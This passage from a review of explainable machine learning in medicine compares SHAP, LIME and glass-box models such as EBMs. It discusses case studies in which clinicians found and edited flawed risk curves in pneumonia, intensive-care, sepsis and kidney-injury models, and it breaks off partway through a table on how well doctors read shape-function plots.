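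Much of this pattern fits the stroke example. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by a value or a distance. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, probably because both hide patches of the image and track the output, so they measure nearly the same thing. On tabular data, they alter the patient's record in different ways.

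### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network to 25 researchers and data scientists. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the team compared each pair of methods using the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best, so typical cases would have shown more disagreement.

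When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the model more accurately, and relying on intuition is particularly risky in medicine. In the five-year mortality model described earlier, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. An accurate explanation of that model would look wrong to a doctor, who might find an inaccurate one more plausible.

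The paper's introduction states that in 86% of responses, practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That percentage is very rough because it comes from only the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This could spare users from conflicting explanations, but it changes the model. It also removes disagreement as a warning sign, because two methods can both mislead even when the model has been trained to make them agree.

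### Separating noise from real change

Running the same method twice on the same model and patient shows how much of a disagreement is noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, did this with a random forest that predicts income from census records. Between repeated runs on the same 120 people, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of a person's attributions varied about five times as much between runs with LIME as with Kernel SHAP. These figures describe the methods at typical settings, not with equal computing budgets.

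LIME also has an error that more sampling cannot remove. Patel measured how well LIME's linear model matched the forest's outputs for the altered copies of each person. The median R² was 0.545, so the linear model accounted for only about half of the variation. LIME's default setting, which sorts each continuous predictor into quartiles and estimates the effect of being in a quartile, raised the median R² to about 0.62, but the coefficient for age then describes an age band instead of a slope.

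Patel's main experiment replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the record reached the trained forest, which was left unchanged. With three bands of equal width, 94% of people had a change in the SHAP value for age that was larger than nearly all of the noise, although their predicted class stayed the same. The forest's AUROC fell only from 0.914 to 0.910, and the three most important predictors usually stayed the same.

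Patel proves that Kernel SHAP on the banded data gives exactly the same values as it would for the original forest applied to a person with the banded age, compared with reference people whose ages are also banded. The explanation changed because the input changed, not because of an error in SHAP. A hospital that records age in bands should expect different waterfall plots from one that records it in years, even if both use the same model with equal accuracy.

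### Disagreement on health records

Early comparisons on health records were mostly demonstrations. Duell, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained XGBoost to predict death in 49,456 synthetic lung-cancer records modelled on English cancer data. They explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which searches for a short rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For their example patient, a 75-year-old man, all three methods put the cancer's spread to other organs first, and Anchors gave it as the only condition. The second-ranked feature was lymph node involvement for SHAP and the tumour's behaviour ("malignant") for LIME.

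LIME's result is odd, because nearly all lung cancers on a cancer register are malignant. This may be because SHAP assigns almost no importance to a value that nearly every reference patient shares, whereas a LIME coefficient can be large even if the altered copies of the patient rarely have any other value. Duell and colleagues conclude that the methods agree on the most important predictor but differ on lower-ranked ones, and that they cannot replace a human expert.

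An earlier preprint, *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Duell, 2021), covered four prediction tasks using the same source of records. For predictions of whether a lung-cancer patient's drug dose would be reduced, SHAP most often ranked weight first, while LIME most often ranked a delay in treatment first. Duell also compared an EBM's importance chart with SHAP values, but the SHAP values came from XGBoost, so any difference could have come from the models rather than the explanation methods. For lung-cancer deaths, XGBoost was right 78% of the time and the EBM 67%. Each row of data was a patient visit, so if visits by the same patient ended up in both the training and the test data, part of XGBoost's lead could have come from recognising patients.

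More recent work on medical text also finds modest overlap. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) measures agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. The index averaged 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, which both work by altering the input, and 0.19 between SHAP and a method based on the model's internal attention. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident. When no clinical term dominated, the attributions spread to minor grammatical words, so the explanations were least stable for the abstracts that were hardest for the model to classify.

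### Agreement across model types

The same explanation method can also give different results for two models that predict about equally well. Using data from 2,422 participants in a long-running Alzheimer's study, Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. The models' accuracies were 92%, 93% and 91%, respectively.

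For every model, the predictor SHAP ranked first was a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a care partner. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the rating is very close to the diagnosis. The next predictors differed between the models. Part of that difference may come from the participants, because the neural network could not handle missing data and used only the 737 participants with complete records.

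The models' SHAP values also grouped patients differently. XGBoost's SHAP values separated the Alzheimer's patients into two clusters, one where the dementia rating contributed more to the prediction and one where a short memory and thinking test did. The neural network's SHAP values formed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, without separate clusters, so the subgroups may partly result from the way trees cut a score into steps. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that each subgroup might benefit from different treatment, but SHAP values don't measure whether a treatment works.

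*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP rankings differ between models on 24 datasets from healthcare, finance and other fields. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, and kept only the cases for which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. The average correlation between SHAP rankings was 0.676 for two tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Correlations were highest between boosted-tree packages, at 0.71 to 0.73. Across all model pairs, 77% of comparisons differed on at least one of the top three predictors.

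Thackshanaramana describes the models as equivalent in their predictions because they agree on the label, which is a loose standard. Two models that give a patient risks of 55% and 95% assign the same label, but there is no reason for their SHAP values to match. The logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate on average than the trees.

According to the study's theorem, the gap between trees and linear models comes from interactions in the data. A curved effect with no interactions would also cause a gap, because the SHAP values of a linear model always lie on a straight line.

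One experiment, meant to rule out random variation in training, compared two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds and found a SHAP rank correlation of exactly 1.000. This result is uninformative because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the two models were almost certainly identical.

Some of the gap may also come from software, since the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, which can differ in scale and in how they fill in hidden predictors. The gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when the study used LIME for every model. Thackshanaramana thinks it shrank because LIME approximates every model with a linear one, which is also plausible.

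Despite these problems, the main result is credible, because Chang and colleagues also found that equally accurate GAMs had different curves. A hospital that replaces a logistic regression with XGBoost should expect the stated reasons for many patients' risks to change, including for patients whose risk category stays the same.

### A survey study with a known answer

In most comparisons, the correct attribution is unknown. A glass-box model can supply one, because its curves show how much each predictor contributes. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, with data from 442,067 respondents to the 2022 edition of a US telephone health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% of respondents who reported a past heart attack.

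With all 39 predictors, ten models had AUROCs of about 0.89, as in earlier papers on the survey. Two of the predictors, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, often follow from heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. The results below use the other 37 predictors, except in a test on data from 2023.

The EBM and XGBoost both reached 0.843. The best of the ten models, a foundation model called TabICL, reached 0.844, but it took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, whereas the EBM took 0.1 seconds. Logistic regression reached 0.8405, so curves and interactions added very little on this dataset. The results therefore show that an EBM can match a black box when curves and interactions add little, but not that it would do so in data with strong interactions.

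Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested the models on later data by training versions with only the 34 predictors that the core questionnaire covered in both 2022 and 2023, then applying them unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023. No model's AUROC fell by more than 0.0016. The researchers also tested conformal prediction, which gives each person a set of possible answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. It met that target overall, but with both the EBM and the black boxes it covered only 82% of people over 60 and 86% of men. Calibrating it separately by age and sex brought coverage to 90% in every group.

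The raw probabilities were also wrong. Training had given extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at least 23 percentage points for the EBM and the other weighted models. A standard correction fixed this without changing the order in which people ranked by risk. Converting the log-odds on such an EBM's curves directly into probabilities would greatly overstate most people's risk.

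### Editing the EBM to narrow a gap between women and men

Bin Tareaf and colleagues set one risk threshold meant to detect 85% of past heart attacks. At that threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Across five random splits of the data, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost.

Because an EBM is a sum of separate parts, it could be edited without retraining. Setting the curve for sex and every pair term involving sex to zero narrowed the gap to 4.3 points. The remaining gap must come from differences between women and men in the other predictors, which include height, weight and smoking. Then adding a constant to the score for each sex, chosen to equalise detection, reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

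| Change | Gap in detection (points) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 67.9% |
| Remove all sex terms | 4.3 | 64.8% |
| Edit the sex terms and add a constant for each sex | 1.0 | 66.4% |
| Keep the model and use a separate threshold for each sex | 1.3 | 66.3% |

Specificity is the share of people without a past heart attack whom the model does not flag. Adding a constant to one group's score has the same effect as moving that group's threshold, so the last two rows nearly match, as expected. Separate thresholds narrowed XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points. Editing the EBM has the advantage that anyone can see exactly what changed and reverse it.

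The repair widened the gap between the sexes in the chance that a flagged person had really had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. When a condition is more common in one group, a model generally cannot equalise both this chance and the measure the repair targeted.

### What the rank correlations measure

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME by comparing their rankings of the EBM's predictors with the importance ranking taken directly from the model. If the rankings cover all 37 predictors, each contains 666 pairs, so Kendall's correlation can be converted into the number of pairs that two rankings order differently.

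| Method | Model explained | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 39 |
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | EBM | 0.724 | 92 |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | EBM | 0.870 | 43 |
| LIME, any number of samples | EBM | About 0.63 | About 125 |

They conclude that the EBM's explanations are exact, that the others are only estimates, and that high-stakes uses call for exact explanations. The numbers support part of this conclusion, but several of the differences between the explanations have causes other than error.

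TreeSHAP explained XGBoost, not the EBM. The tree-based models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the EBM's, but models with such similar predictions can still divide credit differently among correlated predictors. TreeSHAP calculates exact values for trees, so its ranking may be correct for XGBoost and still differ from the EBM's. TreeSHAP on XGBoost also scored higher than Kernel SHAP on the EBM itself, which makes little sense if the correlation used for scoring measures faithfulness.

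The number of samples probably explains much of Kernel SHAP's improvement. For TreeSHAP, which does not sample groups of predictors, the samples must be survey respondents. If the samples for Kernel SHAP are also respondents, the first result ranks predictors by their average contribution over only 25 people. A ranking based on so few people would be unreliable even if it used exact contributions read from the EBM's curves.

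Another difference is that the EBM lists pair terms separately, while SHAP divides each one between its two predictors. In the antibiotic-prescribing example, each predictor therefore has an importance of zero on its own curve but 0.25 under SHAP. A third predictor with an average contribution of 0.1 would rank above both on the curves and below both under SHAP, and neither ranking would be wrong. Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not say how they counted pair terms or whether they ran Kernel SHAP on log-odds or probabilities, which would also affect the ranking.

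LIME's result is the most worrying, because explaining more people did not improve it. Its top ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the EBM's, so the lists shared about six predictors. Part of the gap again arises because LIME's coefficients describe local effects, while the EBM's importances are average contributions. Part is probably error. Importance rankings usually average the sizes of the coefficients and ignore their signs, so random noise around zero does not cancel out and makes weak predictors look important. In either case, LIME is a poor tool for finding which predictors contribute most to an EBM's scores.

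All of these comparisons also use rankings of average importance, which discard the curves. A method that reversed the sign of every attribution would still get a correlation of 1, while one that reproduced every curve almost perfectly could score lower because it swapped two predictors with importances of 0.051 and 0.049.

A cleaner test would use an EBM without pair terms, compute interventional SHAP values in log-odds, and compare each person's value with the height of the curve at that point. The two should be equal, so any gap would be error. Bordt and von Luxburg's check on commuting data, described earlier, did this for one predictor and found almost no gap. LIME can't be tested this way because its coefficients are not supposed to equal the heights of the curves.

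## Case studies on patient records

Hospitals can use explanations to find mistakes in a model before it affects patients, but agreement scores do not test this. Most of the evidence on this use comes from researchers who trained a model on real patient records, inspected its curves or SHAP plots, and reported what seemed wrong.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system in the same project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

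In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without that treatment. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the networks without that predictor, but they had no way to find out what other patterns like it the networks contained. They chose logistic regression because they could correct its weight for asthma by hand.

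In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reanalyzed one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a GAM with pair terms, the type of model now called an EBM. The dataset has 46 predictors and 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
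| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with 10 pair terms | 0.858 |

The differences in accuracy are small, so the safest conclusion is that the readable models lost none. The GAM with pair terms also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and the plot of its asthma term showed this directly. A developer can delete the term by setting it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because every term averages zero over the patients, deleting one does not shift the average score.

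The other plots showed two similar patterns that researchers on the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating this possibility before editing the terms.

Whether the asthma term in the pneumonia model is a flaw depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair only if it will guide treatment. A plot can show a clinician that asthma lowers the risk score, but the clinician has to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see the danger.

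SHAP would probably have exposed the asthma pattern too. If a boosted model had learned it, most patients with asthma would have negative SHAP values for asthma, and a summary plot would show their red dots on the left. However, readers could overlook it if asthma ranks low on the plot. In an additive model, a yes-or-no predictor that a share $p$ of patients have, and that changes the log-odds by $a$, has an average absolute SHAP value of $2p(1-p)|a|$. A condition that 5% of patients have and that changes the log-odds by 0.5 gets 0.048, about the same as a condition that half of patients have and that changes the log-odds by only 0.1. A chart of the top ten predictors could easily omit the rarer condition. EBM importance charts can omit it too, because they usually rank by the same average. Caruana and colleagues suggest also sorting terms by the largest contribution each can make for any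 patient, which would move a rare but strong predictor up the list.

A SHAP plot would not have allowed the repair. If a developer removes asthma as a predictor and retrains a boosted model, the trees can recover some of the pattern from related predictors such as wheezing. Subtracting each patient's SHAP value for asthma does not work either, because SHAP assigns part of every interaction involving asthma to the other predictor. Setting a GAM's asthma term to zero avoids retraining, so the effect cannot shift to other predictors. But any part of the effect that training had already assigned to wheezing remains, just as a gap between women and men remained after the sex terms were removed from the heart-attack model described earlier.

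The same paper also describes a model too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 predictors to predict readmission within 30 days. The GAM with pair terms matched boosted trees (AUROC 0.783 and 0.784), but it had 4,456 terms. Instead of reviewing them all, Caruana and colleagues explained the predictions for three patients using the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four were counts of previous hospital stays. This is close to a waterfall plot cut off after six terms, and a term like the one for asthma would go unnoticed unless it ranked high for one of the three patients.

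### Gaps and spikes from missing values

The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model revealed a fault in the data. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, as expected, but also flat and slightly raised across the normal range. The dataset contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, and 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

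Chen and colleagues trained an EBM on the same records. It adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death throughout this empty range and subtracts 0.04 at zero, the value recorded for patients with normal heart rates. This doesn't affect predictions as long as the hospital keeps entering zero for these patients. If it starts recording true rates, a patient with a pulse of 70 will score 0.26 higher than before, which raises the predicted odds of death by about 30% for no medical reason. Chen and colleagues corrected this by redrawing the curve between 38 and 125 at about the level of the patients coded as zero.

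A SHAP dependence plot would show a dense column of dots at zero, some dots at the extremes, and nothing in between. An attentive reader would notice the gap, but the plot would not show that the model raises the predicted risk of anyone who falls into it, because SHAP plots show only the patients in the data. To see that with a black box, a developer would have to enter the missing heart rates and plot the predictions.

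In the MIMIC-II intensive care records, 60% of patients have no measured P/F ratio, because clinicians often skip the measurement when a patient's blood oxygen seems good. The missing values had been filled in with the average, 323.6. The EBM's curve for predicted deaths dips sharply at that value because most patients there had lungs healthy enough not to test. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 is sicker than these patients but gets the same low score.

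On a SHAP dependence plot for boosted trees, 60% of the dots would form a column at 323.6, mostly at low SHAP values, and this column would be at least as easy to spot as the dip. The EBM also has no advantage in the repair, because the healthy and the sick patients share one point on the curve and no edit can give both groups the right score. Giving missing values their own code and retraining fixes the problem in any tree model.

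Chen and colleagues also automated the search. Their program measures how sharply each curve bends at every step, flags the most extreme 5% or so, and checks whether a flagged step contains the predictor's average. In MIMIC-II, a flagged step contained the average for 4 of the 13 continuous predictors. One of these four spikes, in heart rate, was too small for the researchers to have noticed by eye.

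More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. MissForest, which predicts each missing value with a random forest, and a method that averages values from the most similar patients both spread the untested patients over P/F ratios between 0 and 800. This lowered the predicted risk for patients whose measured ratios were low. Filling in values this way also added many small spikes to the urea curve.

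Chen and colleagues judge the filled-in values against a true ratio near 1,000, which they take to indicate healthy lungs. The ratio is arterial oxygen pressure divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air breathed in. A healthy person breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has an arterial oxygen pressure of around 100 mm Hg, so their ratio is about 480, and readings near 1,000 are probably recording errors. The filled-in values are therefore less far off than Chen and colleagues imply, though mixing healthy patients with those at very low ratios is still dangerous. Nobody could have spotted the mistake about healthy ratios from the curves, because a smooth fall in risk towards 1,000 looks sensible.

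EBMs can also show why values are missing. Chen and colleagues trained one to predict whether a patient's sodium result was missing, and it had an AUROC of 0.98. The curve for bilirubin, a liver marker, was flat wherever bilirubin had been measured and much higher where it was missing, because the broad blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium too.

### A review of 85 terms in an intensive-care model

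Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, had a team review every term in a model and record a verdict on each. In most of the other cases, the researchers describe only the plots that caught their attention.

The model predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within three days. The data came from 15,589 stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany, of which 5.7% had that outcome. The researchers turned 169 clinical variables into 1,423 predictors, such as the lowest heart rate in the last four hours. They used software to select 80 curves and five heat maps, few enough for people to review in a reasonable time.

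Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed the 85 terms in four hours, about three minutes per term. They agreed beforehand on four possible problems: a term could reproduce a disparity in health care, reflect an artefact of how the data arose, contradict medical knowledge, or be impossible to interpret. They found no disparities, but they found other problems with 33 terms and removed 18. Of the removed terms, ten were uninterpretable, six contained artefacts and six contradicted medical knowledge, with some having more than one problem.

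Five of the removed curves concerned partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a measure of how quickly blood clots. One of them gave patients a lower risk if their highest PTT in three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team compared the histograms under the curves and realised that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured PTT, so what the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied. The team also marked as a problem a curve that gave a higher risk to patients with a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) between about 25% and 28.5% than to those just below that range, although a falling haematocrit should be a bad sign.

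The team removed all five heat maps as uninterpretable, although they had the highest importance of any terms in the model. The physicians could grasp what each heat map showed, such as risk by age and variation in blood acidity, but not what it meant for a patient, because clinicians do not normally combine those measurements. This supports Koike's complaint about pair terms more than Chen and colleagues' view that a heat map does not reduce interpretability.

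Because so few patients return, Hegselmann and colleagues mainly judged accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). It summarises the share of flagged patients who return as the model flags more patients, and random guessing would score about 0.06.

| Model | Terms | PR-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, all predictors | 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM after automatic selection | 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
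| The same with pair terms | 80 curves, 5 heat maps | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| EBM after the team's review | 67 curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, all predictors | Not readable | 0.123 | 0.665 |

The improvement that Hegselmann and colleagues report from the review is relative to the model with heat maps. The 80 curves alone had already done as well or better. Removing 13 curves, as the physicians did, left the AUROC unchanged and lowered the PR-AUC by 0.011, well within the variation of about 0.02 to 0.03 between training periods. The review therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, and the gain came from dropping heat maps that had made the model worse.

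For the boosted trees, a SHAP dependence plot for PTT could have shown the same low-risk band. The histogram exposed the problem, and developers can print one under either kind of plot. The repair would have been harder because the developer would have had to remove every PTT predictor and retrain. The review was feasible mainly because the reviewed model had 85 terms, whereas nobody would read 1,423 dependence plots.

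### Curves that physicians redrew

Deleting a term removes its whole curve, even when only part of the curve is wrong. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced software that lets clinicians reshape part of a curve without writing code. The paper gives a hypothetical scenario based on the pneumonia data, in which the age curve falls steeply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. XGBoost and random forest models, which were about as accurate, had the same error. A doctor could use the software to select that end of the curve and raise it to the level of patients just below 100.

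Wang and colleagues state that the drop is harder to detect in the two black boxes. A SHAP dependence plot for age would still show it as a few low dots at the far right, although a reader might dismiss them as noise. The shape-function curve makes the drop look more definite than the data justify, because very few patients were over 95. The error bars in the 2015 model were wide enough to fit a constant risk from 90 onwards.

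*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a physician on the team edited a GAM during a video call with three other researchers. The physician had trained the model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its AUROC was 0.865.

The curve for body temperature was U-shaped, which made sense because both fever and a very low temperature are signs of sepsis. But it had a peak at 96°F, and the physician replaced this with a straight line because there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked and so gave the sepsis treatment too late for the model to count it. The physician flattened the dip so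 that the model would not underestimate the risk for children in this range. Above 104°F, where the curve wobbled, the software fitted the closest curve that never falls. The physician said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

A SHAP dependence plot for XGBoost might show the dip at 103°F, if scatter from interactions did not blur it, but developers could not correct the model by editing the plot. XGBoost lets them force the prediction to rise steadily with a predictor, but only across the predictor's whole range and only by retraining. That could fix the age problem but not the temperature problem, because risk should fall and then rise with temperature.

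Easy editing also makes harmful edits easy, so *GAM Changer* recalculates accuracy after every change, for all patients or for a subgroup such as girls. It shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients, keeps a history where users can write a reason for each edit, and requires them to confirm all edits before saving.

The accuracy figures can reveal a clumsy edit, but they are weak evidence that an edit is correct, because the software tests the edited model on records from the same hospital, which reflect the same treatment effects as the original curve. If the dip at 103°F arose from delayed treatment, removing it should make the model slightly less accurate on those records, even if it makes the model safer. The sepsis model poses a further difficulty because it predicts whether doctors gave treatment. Its curves therefore describe doctors' past decisions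 as well as the children's illness, and the edits change only the parts that looked odd.

### Kidney injury after cisplatin

Cisplatin is a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. A Japanese group has explained predictions of this injury with both SHAP attributions and shape-function plots. In *シスプラチン誘発性急性腎障害の発症を予測する機械学習モデルの構築と予測根拠の分析*, 英, 亀谷 and 水野 (2022) built models for patients outside intensive care and reported that the SHAP plots agreed with medical knowledge about the injury.

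In *Predicting Cisplatin-Induced Acute Kidney Injury Using Generalized Additive Models*, Nishizawa, Hanabusa and colleagues used additive models to make the SHAP step unnecessary. They trained on 1,014 patients from 2006 to 2012 and tested on 226 from 2013, using eight predictors. The AUROC was 0.733 for a GAM with smooth curves, 0.731 for an EBM, and 0.723 for both XGBoost and logistic regression. A test set of 226 patients is too small to distinguish these results.

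The researchers judged the curves by whether they matched clinical thresholds. In both models, a blood albumin below about 3.5 g/dl raised the predicted risk, which agrees with clinical experience. In the EBM, the risk began to rise at cisplatin doses above about 100 mg a day, the level clinicians also regard as high. In the GAM, it began to rise above about 130 mg. The curves for creatinine, the most direct measure of kidney function among the predictors, differed somewhat between the two models, and the researchers could not explain why.

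The match on dose is weaker evidence than it seems. As with the SHAP thresholds for HbA1c described earlier, the point where a curve turns positive depends on the patients in the dataset. The GAM's dose curve was almost a straight line, and a straight line that averages zero over the patients crosses zero at their average dose, so the 130 mg threshold may only reflect the hospital's typical cisplatin dose.

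*Ante- and Post-Hoc Explanations for Prediction Models of Cisplatin-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Nishizawa, Hanabusa and colleagues, 2023) compared GAMs, with and without pair terms, to an XGBoost model explained with SHAP, and assessed how consistent each explanation was with current medical knowledge. Any difference could come from the models instead of the explanation methods, as in Duell's comparison of an EBM with SHAP on XGBoost. Computing SHAP values for the GAM itself would separate the two causes. Agreement with medical knowledge is also a poor criterion for choosing between the methods, since the group had already found that SHAP plots and GAM curves both broadly met it.

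### Intensive-care mortality and a panel of four experts

Dingle (2023) trained seven models on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III to predict death from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours, and asked clinical experts to review the explanations. The work is a master's thesis from Lakehead University in Canada, titled *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making Using White Box*. The glass-box models were linear, so the study compares SHAP with the weights of a linear model rather than with shape functions.

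The best black box in the thesis was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with a reported AUROC of 0.760, against 0.741 for logistic regression. But the reported AUROCs change with the threshold for predicting death, and a true AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The figures equal the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold. The LSTM therefore led by 0.0185 on that average at one chosen threshold. Its lead in true AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, might be larger or smaller.

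Four experts reviewed plots of each predictor's hourly importance. They found that the two strongest neural networks emphasised what clinicians would expect. The weaker models, including logistic regression, put too little emphasis on low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that intensive-care staff rely on heavily. Dingle concludes that black-box models can give reliable, partly transparent predictions if developers validate the explanations.

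The plots could not have revealed a problem like asthma, because Dingle removed the signs from the linear weights and SHAP values before averaging. A predictor that wrongly lowered risk would look the same as one that correctly raised it, so the experts could judge whether a model used the right measurements but not whether it used them in the right direction. The linear weights were also at a disadvantage, because each measurement appears up to 48 times, once per hour, and a linear model can divide weight almost arbitrarily among such closely correlated predictors. This may partly explain the erratic weights the panel saw.

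### Limits of case studies

Researchers choose which cases to publish, and they present the plots alongside their own interpretation. The pneumonia paper shows 28 of its 56 terms and describes them as some of the more interesting ones. Caruana is also an author of the missing-values study and both *GAM Changer* papers, so much of the evidence for reading and editing curves comes from people who developed the method. The Münster review is more informative because the team judged every term, but nobody knows how many flaws they missed, since there is no complete list of the flaws in a real model.

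The asthma pattern, the most famous case, is a weaker test of shape plots because researchers had known about it for some twenty years by 2015 and knew where to look. The gap in heart rates is better evidence because earlier users of the data had not noticed it.

Readers are also tempted to explain details of a curve that may be noise. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they add that the second jump may be an artefact and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. The Münster team noticed that they often made up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust the model when a curve was hard to understand. A possible example comes from the cisplatin study, where the EBM found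 a combined effect of dose and albumin. The researchers reasoned that well-nourished patients are in better health and therefore get more of the drug, but the curve for dose already accounts for a higher dose.

A reviewer who deletes whatever contradicts medical knowledge will also delete true findings that medicine has not yet recognised. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a second team would have removed different terms, and they kept 15 terms that had problems because it was so hard to decide which to remove. Removing a term because it looks odd is cautious, but the review could not show that doing so was correct.

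Even the explanation for the asthma result depends on what clinicians know about admissions, because the records do not show how the same patients would have fared without intensive care. Finding out would require withholding that care from some of them, and Caruana and colleagues note that such experiments are usually unethical.

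## Reading tests, ratings and interviews with clinicians

The case studies show what developers and their medical colleagues can find in a plot when they are checking a model. Most clinicians will have less time and training to read the same plots. Researchers have tested clinicians' understanding with questions that have right answers, and have asked them which displays they prefer and whether the displays would help them at work.

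A clinician can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a doctor may correctly read from a waterfall plot that raised creatinine increased the predicted risk, but then make the mistake described earlier and subtract the SHAP value as if that gave the risk with a normal result. The same doctor may still like the plot or call it useful.

### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

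In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested 12 doctors at the University Hospital Münster on shape functions. Four had a research background, four were specialists and four were residents. None knew about the test beforehand.

The plots came from a GAM with pair terms that uses data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. To keep the model small, the researchers summarised each of 17 measurements by its average and standard deviation, which gave 34 curves, and added 34 heat maps for the pair terms. Its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GAM with 714 predictors, so making the model small enough to review reduced its accuracy somewhat.

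The test used eight plots: two curves for averages, two curves for standard deviations, and four heat maps. In each pair of similar plots, one agreed with medical knowledge and the other contradicted it. The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then answered on paper, with an interactive version of the plots on a screen. For each plot they did three tasks:

- read off the risk at a given value, such as a respiratory rate of 37.93 breaths per minute
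- find a value that gives a stated risk
- judge three to five yes-or-no statements about the shape, such as whether 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30

| Doctors | Correct when reading values | Correct on statements about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Research background | 89% | 82% |
| Specialists | 100% | 89% |
| Residents | 84% | 78% |
| All 12 | 91% | 83% |

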